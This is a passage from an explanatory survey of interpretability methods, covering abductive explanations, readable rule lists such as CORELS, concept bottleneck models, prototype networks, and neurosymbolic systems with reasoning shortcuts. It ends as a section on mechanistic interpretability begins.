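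Real networks needed far more prototypes, on average about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for cars and 239 for birds. Ten were usually not enough except for the digits, so the standard short explanations seldom guaranteed the answer. Another version of the method lists pairs of patches and prototypes, and uses the distances between prototypes to limit the values it has not listed. It needs no solver, but its explanations for birds averaged 671 pairs when the network was right and 98,000 when it was wrong. A very long explanation might therefore be a sign of a mistake. Soria and colleagues concede that people cannot use explanations with thousands of parts, and conclude that prototype networks are less interpretable than their designers claimed. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways.

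### Inputs that never occur

Explanations can also be long because the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones like some of TREPAN's made-up examples, so a feature may have to stay in an explanation only to rule out people who could not exist.

One remedy is to restrict the inputs that an explanation must cover. Suppose that everyone with heavy debts has also missed a payment, so b = 1 never occurs with a = 0. For the applicant with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, fixing b is then enough to guarantee the decision, so the abductive explanation shrinks from {a, b} to {b}. However, someone has to supply the restriction, and the guarantee fails for any applicant who breaks it. The shorter explanation also depends on facts about both the lender's customers and the network. It leaves out the missed payment, even though the unit would approve the applicant if they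 hadn't missed one.

Another remedy is to allow some exceptions. A set S is sufficient with probability δ if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ≥ δ,

where x is the actual input and z is a random input that shares the values of the features in S. If the warning signs are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, an applicant with a missed payment has a 3/4 chance of refusal. For δ = 0.75, {a} is therefore a sufficient explanation.

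Probabilities make the search harder, because adding a true fact can make a sufficient explanation insufficient. Once a lender also knows that the job is long-held, the chance of refusal falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so {a, c} is not sufficient even though {a} is. The deletion method can therefore fail to find a minimal explanation. Starting from all three signs, it cannot free a or b, since either step leaves a chance of only 1/2. It then frees c and stops at {a, b}, although a alone is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues report that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard even for decision trees, although the strict version is easy for them.

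Bassan and colleagues also proved that the difficulty disappears for global explanations, which require the probability to reach δ on average over all inputs. Adding a feature never lowers this average. For the lender's unit, the average is 1/2 with no signs known, 5/8 with one, 3/4 with two and 1 with all three. A program can therefore find a minimal global explanation in reasonable time, even for a neural network, if it takes the probabilities from a fixed set of data. Such an explanation shows which features matter overall, but not why the lender refused a particular applicant.

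### What the proof covers

A strict abductive explanation is faithful to the model's behaviour by definition, since no input with the listed values can produce a different output. LIME and surrogate trees do not guarantee this. When a program proves sufficiency only for a sample of inputs, for small changes to the input or with a given probability, the explanation is faithful within those limits, which the reader needs to know.

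The proof does not show how the network computes its output. In the three-unit network that checks pairs of warning signs, the solver works with different constraints but reaches the same results, {a, b} for the abductive explanation and {a} and {b} for the contrastive ones. The results must be the same because the definitions refer only to inputs and outputs. The solver uses every weight, and the interval check follows values through each layer, but only to rule out a counterexample. Explanations over prototypes show a little more of the computation because they list values that the network's last layer uses, but they do not explain how earlier layers produced those values.

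{a, b} gives the applicant a sound basis for contesting the refusal. To an engineer, it looks just like Rule 1, and the proof does not show that the single unit contains no such rule.

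## Models built to be readable, from 2018

In the lender's rule program, an engineer can find Rule 1 by reading the code. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that important decisions, such as whether to grant parole, should come from models that people can read in this way. She wanted programs to learn from data, choosing only among models simple enough to follow, rather than use rules that specialists write by hand.

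### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Her argument goes like this:

1. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the two always agreed, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. In practice they sometimes disagree. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases and nobody knows which, users cannot trust it in any particular case.
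3. Even when the two agree, they may use different features.
4. Many important decisions rely on tables of meaningful features, such as age and past debts. On such data, a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
5. So there is usually no good reason to accept a black box for these decisions.

Her example of the third step is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these records, so a model that uses race could approximate COMPAS's scores even if COMPAS does not use race.

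The first step is true of a readable surrogate for a whole model, but not of every explanation. An abductive explanation such as {a, b} is provably true of one decision but could not replace the model. An exact decision tree agrees with its network on every input but may be too large to read. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to treating faithfulness as all or nothing also counts against the second step. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about accuracy, because if readable models were much less accurate, a hospital might reasonably prefer a black box with an imperfect explanation.

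Rudin bases this claim partly on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find problems in the data, and fixing these led to much larger improvements. She also suggests that many different models often fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and that the more such models there are, the more likely one of them is to be simple. She calls these models the Rashomon set.

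### A rule list for predicting re-arrest

Rudin's main example comes from CORELS, a program that she helped to develop. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, ran it on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of the resulting models is:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
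- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule is worth including only if it corrects more than 0.5% of the cases. The program had about 122 conditions to choose from, which can form some 211 million lists of four rules. It builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any continuation could reach. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and gets 33% of cases wrong, for a total of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. If the first two rules of another list already get 34% of cases wrong, its total must be at least 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so the program can discard every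 list that starts with those two rules. When nothing is left to try, it has proved that no list made from these conditions has a lower total on the training data. CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes.

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, learned a list from nine of them, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. That difference is negligible, since both figures varied by nearly two points between parts. Neither method predicts well. About 46% of the people faced a new charge, so predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

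COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and Rudin points out that if typists get 1% of them wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. But COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and judging by its documentation, she thinks people could read it if its owner published it. The comparison is good evidence that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of complicated models. Angelino and colleagues report that their lists were as accurate as more complicated methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

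The lists were not clearly fairer than COMPAS. The lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black people than for white people. None of the best lists used race, even when race was available to CORELS. But because the lists are readable, anyone can see that a likely cause is their use of prior offences. Black people in the records had 4.4 prior offences on average, compared with 2.6 for white people.

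### Limits of the argument

A rule can be readable without including the reason it holds. MYCIN's rule about tetracycline also left out its reason, but a doctor could supply it. CORELS found its rules by counting, and perhaps nobody knows why three prior offences should be the limit. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models only predict and that nobody should base policy on them, partly because the models do not identify causes.

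Having many equally good models is also a problem for the people they are used to judge. The ten tests produced slightly different lists because each used slightly different training data. For a 23-year-old with two prior offences, three of the ten lists predict a new charge and seven do not. Each list accurately shows how its prediction is made, but the prediction depends on which records happened to be in the training data.

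Rudin's claim about accuracy is also weaker for images and language, where the inputs are pixels or words instead of a table of meaningful features. No readable model comes close to a large language model at writing or answering questions. Rudin accepts that deep networks greatly improved image recognition. For these tasks she recommends building some readability into the network itself.

### Named concepts inside a network

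A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Suppose the lender receives scanned bank statements and letters instead of a completed form. A network g could read the scans x and estimate whether each of the three warning signs is present. The two-of-three unit, f, would then make the decision. The answer is f(g(x)), so the scans can affect it only through the three estimates.

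Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this design on two tasks. In the first, the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 examples of knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In the second, it identified 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. People had already labelled the concepts in the training data. The researchers trained f and g in three ways and compared the results with an ordinary network:

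| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Bird species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on g's predictions | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where doctors use these same concepts to decide the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

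A user can correct a concept and run f again. If the lender's network mistakes a refund for a missed payment, a clerk can set a to 0 and see whether the decision changes. To simulate such corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the labels in the data. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with the birds, but a large improvement required several of them. These results are probably optimistic, especially for the birds, because the simulated expert never made a mistake.

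Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species one kind of background in training, then shuffled the backgrounds among species for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, while the bottleneck trained as a whole got 48.2% wrong. The bottleneck probably did better because several species share each attribute, so no attribute goes with a single background.

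The design guarantees that the answer depends only on the concept predictions, but it does not make either part of the model readable. An ordinary deep network still handles the step from an X-ray to "bone spur". In the X-ray models, f, the step from concepts to answer, was also a neural network, though a small one with three layers. When the researchers replaced it with a simple weighted sum, which is easier to read, corrections helped less, and they could not explain why.

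### Concepts that carry more than their names

One of the X-ray models got slightly worse when Koh and colleagues corrected its concepts. They had trained both parts of the model together and given the concept labels little weight, so the number labelled "bone spur" did not match bone spurs closely, and f had learned to use whatever that number did represent.

A related problem is leakage, in which the concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. This is possible because each prediction is a number rather than a yes or no. The lender's network could output 0.9 for a missed payment by an applicant from one district and 0.8 for a missed payment by anyone else. A clerk would read both as "missed payment", but f could learn to treat them differently. The refusal letter would then list the missed payment and omit the district.

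De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, describe a test that replaces a model's concepts with random words. The model should then fail, but earlier researchers found that it could be about as accurate as before. With enough concepts, the last layer can recover most of the original network's activity from their values, whatever the concepts are called.

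The way training pictures are labelled can also cause leakage. In one earlier system, a program looked for each concept only in pictures of the classes it belonged to. If "teapot" is labelled as present only in pictures of crows, the unit for "teapot" learns to recognise crows. When De Santis and colleagues gave this system random words as concepts, it identified birds almost as well as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction.

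Their own method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Polytechnic of Milan, takes the concepts from a network that is already trained:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of one layer using a few active units at a time.
2. Show a language model that can process images ten pictures that activate a unit strongly and ten that do not, and have it name the difference. It may not use the name of a class.
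3. Have the same language model mark each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 pictures.
4. Train a new concept layer on these labels, followed by a weighted sum that gives the answer.

They also limit how many concepts contribute to a prediction. A concept's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. The program counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 50, 25, 12, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the first five add up to 96 out of 100, so the count is five. In the main comparison, this count averaged five over all pictures and classes, so some predictions can involve more than five concepts. The full list for ImageNet had 2,648 concepts.

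| Task | Original network | New method | Best earlier bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The new method was clearly more accurate than earlier bottlenecks with equally short explanations, but still 3 to 7 points less accurate than the original network. When the model misclassified a harmless-looking skin lesion as a carcinoma, its explanation showed that the cause was a detected concept, "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and removing that concept corrected the answer.

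Leakage was still a problem. With about five concepts per prediction, real concepts gave more accurate results than random words on the bird dataset, but with ten or more the two were similarly accurate. De Santis and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no systematic way to check whether a model has learned a concept as intended. The same doubt applies to networks that learn concepts under logical constraints. The new model takes its concepts from the original network but is trained separately, and it often gives different answers. Its explanations describe how its own last layer works and only approximate the original network.

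### Comparing a picture with stored examples

Prototype networks, like the one that told two kinds of penguin apart, do not need labelled concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a list of at least 128 numbers.
2. The program compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. If the squared distance between them is d², the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
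3. For each prototype, the program keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

Each species has ten prototypes. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a stored head of that species, and its wing scored 4.4 against a stored wing. These scores contributed to the total that decided the answer.

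Training first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes to bring each picture closer to at least one prototype of its own species and move it further from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species, so that a user can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights of the last layer so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

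Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks. On cropped pictures of birds, it was more accurate than the original network in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but a user would have three times as many prototypes to examine.

According to the review *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider the design readable because the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the answer depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, so the explanation is faithful to the network's last steps. The third is less certain, because a user sees two heads side by side but the network compares two lists of numbers, and the match might depend on colour, shape or something in the background.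 The best-matching prototypes also may not be enough to guarantee the answer, as the penguin example showed.

### Whether readable models help their users

Rudin expects readable models to make mistakes easier to find. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with four experiments and about 3,800 people in total. The participants, who were not experts, estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in the simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two features or eight, but its rounded predictions were the same in every group for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

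In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them would have improved their estimates. One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it. People who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave the same results.

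In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layout, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake when they had no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

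These experiments used one kind of model, one task and no experts, so a doctor with a familiar scoring system might do better. They are still strong evidence that a readable model does not automatically help people notice its mistakes. The formula did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who chose the unusual apartments because they could see from its weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Someone with time to study a whole model may find a fault that a person judging one apartment misses, even when both can see the formula.

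## Networks joined to logic engines, from 2018

A concept bottleneck model has to learn how to get from its named concepts to an answer. When people already know the rule for that step, a program can apply it instead. A neurosymbolic system uses both a neural network and an explicit logical component to produce an answer. The lender, for example, could train a network to estimate the three warning signs from scanned documents, then pass its estimates to Rules 1, 2 and 3. The network would handle perception, which hand-written rules had failed at, and the logic engine would do the reasoning and leave a trace.

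In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet call a system neurosymbolic only when symbols with well-defined meanings are used directly in training or inference. Many researchers expect such systems to be easy to interpret because people already use symbols to explain things. But in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel--Delétie and Sarker note that researchers generally judge the interpretability of their own systems.

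### Adding the digits in two pictures

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a logic programming language in which every fact can have a probability. In their version, a neural network can supply the probabilities. One of their tasks is to add two handwritten digits. Each training example consists of two pictures and their total, and nobody labels the digits themselves. The program has one rule: if the first picture shows the digit m and the second shows n, the total is m + n. Training works as follows:

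1. The network gives each picture ten probabilities, one for each digit.
2. The logic engine finds every pair of digits that adds up to the known total.
3. It multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds up the products, which gives the probability of the total.
4. It calculates how this probability would change with each of the network's outputs. Backpropagation carries these slopes back through the network and adjusts the weights to make the known total more probable.

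In symbols, the probability of a total y is

P(y) = Σ<sub>m + n = y</sub> p<sub>1</sub>(m) p<sub>2</sub>(n),

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the network's probabilities for the two pictures.

If the known total is 8, the network might give the first picture a probability of 0.8 for 3 and 0.2 for 8, and the second 0.6 for 5, 0.3 for 0 and 0.1 for 6. The pairs that add up to 8 are 3 + 5, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and 8 + 0, with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the probability of a total of 8 is 0.54. Its slope is 0.6 with respect to the probability that the first picture is a 3, and 0.3 with respect to the probability that it is an 8, so training favours 3. Other examples, in which similar pictures appear with different partners, help to determine which digit a picture shows.

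Manhaeve and colleagues compared this system with an ordinary network that had one output for each of the 19 possible totals. Their system learned faster and ended up more accurate. With a small change to the program, it could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, which the ordinary network could not do. It was somewhat less accurate on these longer numbers because errors in reading the digits accumulate.

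After training, the system can show a proof: the first picture is a 3, the second is a 5, and 3 + 5 = 8. The proof is faithful to the process from the digits onwards, though a user who sees only the most probable proof misses the 0.06 probability from 8 + 0. It does not explain why the network took the first picture for a 3. It ends at a probability from the network, much as MYCIN's trace ended at "You said so" when a doctor asked how it knew the Gram stain. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the logical and neural sides as treating each other as black boxes. The logic engine uses the network's outputs and returns gradients, but never uses its weights.

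Some neurosymbolic systems do not use their rules to produce answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), describes semantic loss, a method that penalises a network during training when its outputs break the rules. After training, the network answers without using the rules and may break them on new inputs. Citing the rules as the reason for such an answer would describe how the network was trained, not how it got the answer. Another method, logic tensor networks, replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 so that training can use gradients.

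### Right answers from the wrong symbols

Training on totals rewards the network for a correct total even when it has misread the digits. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem, called a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A system that takes a reasoning shortcut gives accurate answers that obey its rules, but its concepts do not mean what their names suggest.

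Exclusive-or is the simplest case. The input is two pictures, each of a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the network takes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0:

| True bits | Correct answer | Bits from the network | Answer from those bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

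A network that swaps 0 and 1 always gets the right answer, even though it misreads both bits. More training data would not help, because the table already contains every possible input. If the task were addition, the error would be detectable, because the swap would turn 0 + 0 into 1 + 1 and give the wrong total.

When both pictures show 0, the trace is "both bits are 1, so they match". The trace is faithful to the process, because the logic engine did take this step, but anyone who looks at the pictures can see that it is false. This goes further than concept leakage, because the concept's value stands for something else altogether.

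The lender's rules allow the same kind of mistake because they treat the three warning signs alike. Suppose the network reports a new job when it finds a missed payment, and vice versa. Every decision would still be correct, but the applicant with a missed payment, heavy debts and a long-held job would get a letter listing the debts and a new job as the reasons. If the lender then deleted Rule 1, so that a missed payment and heavy debts were no longer enough for a refusal, this applicant would still be refused under Rule 3, and people with heavy debts and a new job would get loans instead.

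Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops correctly every time, but gives "red light" as the reason. If engineers reuse it in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are people in the road.

### How common shortcuts are

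The number of possible shortcuts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. If n<sub>y</sub> combinations lead to the answer y, a network can exchange or merge them freely without making a mistake. When every combination can occur, the number of ways to assign concepts and still get every answer right is

Π<sub>y</sub> n<sub>y</sub><sup>n<sub>y</sub></sup>.

If the task is to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, four combinations lead to each answer. That makes 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 assignments, only one of which is correct. The lender's rules also give four combinations for a refusal and four for an approval, so the number of assignments is the same.

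A network that processes all the bits together can use any of these assignments, but one that must process each bit separately, in the same way, can use far fewer. With three bits, only the correct reading is left, because swapping 0 and 1 in all three would reverse the answer. With two bits, the swapped reading is also possible, because swapping both leaves the answer unchanged.

Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks on the three-bit task and on digit addition, with every combination present in the training data. For each system, they trained networks until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly, then measured how many had learned a shortcut:

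| Task and design | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits, processed together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, digits processed together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, processed separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Processing the digits separately works for addition because two pictures of the same digit must add up to twice that digit, which fixes its value. The original DeepProbLog program applied one digit network to each picture, so no shortcut was possible when the training data included all the pairs. The result shows how much avoiding shortcuts depended on that design choice, which is separate from the logic.

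Processing each digit separately is no longer enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In a second experiment, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The pairs made up of even digits were 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network that misreads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 1, 3, 5, 5 and 7 still gets all four totals right: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 7 = 12. The odd digits allow similar mistakes.

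Marconato and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, reconstruction, makes the network keep enough information to redraw the pictures. The second is a penalty for using some digits much more often than others. The third supplies correct labels for two digits, 4 and 9. The table shows how well the networks identified digits, on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
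|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Even use of digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Even use and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without any remedy, the systems scored between 85 and 99 for their totals and almost 0 for the digits behind them. The failure of the labels is surprising because, in principle, they determine how every digit must be read. If 4 is read as 4, the totals are correct only if 6 is read as 6, 8 as 8, and so on. The correct reading was the only one that fitted all the data, but training did not find it. Shortcuts therefore arise partly from how networks learn, and not only from what the rules allow.

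Adding a second task helped more than any of these. In another experiment, the networks were trained only on the pairs 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Trained on the totals alone, all three systems scored about 0 on recognising the digits. When they also had to give the product, they scored above 98. A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets every total right, but it gives the product of 0 and 2 as 1 instead of 0.

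The last experiment used real driving scenes, with four possible actions and 21 concepts such as "red light" and "road clear". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Training on labelled concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the labels were poor, and even a network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3. The gap between 39.4 and about 60 is therefore better evidence of shortcuts than the gap between 39.4 and 100.

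### Remedies since 2023

Labelling every concept would remove the problem, but these systems are attractive partly because they avoid that expense. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues' overview describes one tool that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows and another that checks whether the rules allow any at all. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In its example, a network must match four outputs to four digits, and swapping the concepts 1 and 2 still satisfies every constraint.

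Developers can also train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. Networks that fit the data perfectly must predict the same concepts if the task has no shortcuts, but they will probably learn different shortcuts if it has many. Disagreement is therefore a warning sign, though agreement is weaker evidence because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, change how the network connects to the logic engine. They tie each network output to exactly one logical statement instead of passing on a spread of probabilities. They report significantly fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks, which are much simpler than driving scenes. The overview concludes that no effective remedy yet avoids substantial labelling costs.

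A system that uses shortcuts can be just as accurate in its answers, and if its logic engine produces those answers, they still obey its rules. But shortcuts make its explanations less reliable and its concepts harder to reuse elsewhere. A developer who claims that a neurosymbolic system produces its own explanations should therefore report the accuracy of its concepts as well as its answers.

### Language models that write for a solver

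Large language models can serve as the network by translating a problem stated in words into code or logic, which another program then solves. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had a model translate each question into a mixture of comments and executable code. For arithmetic word problems, the code was Python, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. On nine of ten sets of questions, this method was more accurate than having the model reason in plain text.

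The answer comes from running the code, so the code is a faithful account of how the second stage reached it. When a model answers by itself, the text it writes beforehand may not show how it reached the answer. However, Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation into code remains opaque. The code can also be uninformative. If the model worked out the answer internally and wrote a program that just prints "42", the program would faithfully show where the output came from but not why the answer is 42.

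Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) built a similar system for logic puzzles, *Logic-LM*. The model translates the puzzle into a formal language, a solver works out the answer, and if the solver returns an error message, the model revises its translation. When no translation runs, the system falls back on the model's own written reasoning. With GPT-4 as the translator, the results on two sets of questions were:

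| Questions | Translations that ran | Correct answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (everyday English with logical conclusions) | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| AR-LSAT (puzzles from law school admission tests) | 32.6% | 60.0% |

The second column matters more for explanation, because when a translation does not run, the user at least knows that something is wrong. About one in five translations that ran on FOLIO led to a wrong answer, as did two in five on the law school puzzles. The solver reached these wrong answers by valid derivation from premises that misrepresented the puzzle. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to the error rates of current models, but better translation does not remove this kind of error.

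For example, a lender's policy might include the sentence "only applicants with savings get a loan". A correct translation is "if someone gets a loan, they have savings", but a careless translation might reverse this to "if someone has savings, they get a loan". Given an applicant with savings, the solver will use the second version to prove that they get a loan. Each step of the proof is correct, so a reader who checks only the proof will find nothing wrong. Someone has to compare the formula with the original sentence to catch the mistake.

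Later systems try to automate some of this comparison. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Bayless, Buliani and colleagues at Amazon translate a statement several times and use logic to check whether the translations are equivalent. They report soundness above 99%, meaning that their system very rarely approves a statement that does not follow from the policy. Comparing several translations is a much stronger safeguard than relying on one, though they can all contain the same error, especially if they come from the same model. The system also relies on an earlier translation of the policy itself, which people can inspect and correct before anyone uses it.

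Mättas and colleagues count a language model connected to a tool as neurosymbolic only if the model produces something with a precise meaning, such as a program or a query, that explicit rules then execute or check. This distinction also helps in judging explanations, because the solver's guarantee covers only the part that it executes or checks.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

In mathematics, a symbolic system can check a network's work instead of doing the reasoning for it. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, whether a person or a network wrote it.

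*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a neural network with a search for Lean proofs. The network suggests next steps and estimates which are promising, Lean carries them out, and the search continues from the results. The network then trains on each completed proof. For difficult problems, AlphaProof also creates many variants and trains on those before returning to the original.

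At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved completely. Some of its solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants have. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. A mistranslation makes a competition proof worthless, because it proves the wrong statement, but it matters less in training, where a wrongly translated problem is still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

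A checked proof shows that the formal statement is true, and readers can examine each step. It does not show how the network found the proof, because it leaves out the abandoned attempts and the reasons the network chose one step over another. In this respect it resembles Wick and Thompson's reconstructed explanations for expert systems. The omission does not matter to a mathematician checking whether a theorem holds, but an engineer can learn very little from successful proofs about when the network will fail.

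In research mathematics, if a network writes a proof in ordinary prose, mathematicians have to check the argument themselves. If it writes the proof in Lean, the kernel checks the steps, and mathematicians can concentrate on whether the definitions and the final statement express the intended theorem. A correct proof in either form doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

A correct proof may not even help people understand the theorem. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used no neural network in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². For 3, 4 and 5, for instance, at least one must be red and at least one blue. Each such triple gives two logical conditions, and a solver can search for a colouring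 that meets them all.

A colouring exists up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The first half is easy to check because Heule and colleagues presented a colouring. For the second half, the program had to rule out every colouring of 7,825 numbers. It split the problem into many cases and solved them in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, and a separate program confirmed it.

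Every step of that proof is explicit, and a reader could check any one of them. But reading all of it at 2,000 characters a minute would take about 190,000 years. The proof shows that 7,825 is the limit but gives no reason for it that a person could grasp.

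## Reading the mechanisms inside networks, from 2020

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the steps a network takes between input and output. Surrogates, input scores and solvers mostly describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, and a checked proof does not show how a network found it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the field as reverse engineering what a network has learned into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. The explanation is meant to be faithful to the network's process, so the evidence for it has to come from inside the network.

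### Circuits in an image network

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of Google's image network InceptionV1. They argued that many of its units respond to something a person can name, and that people can read the weights between such units as circuits. A circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out an identifiable computation.

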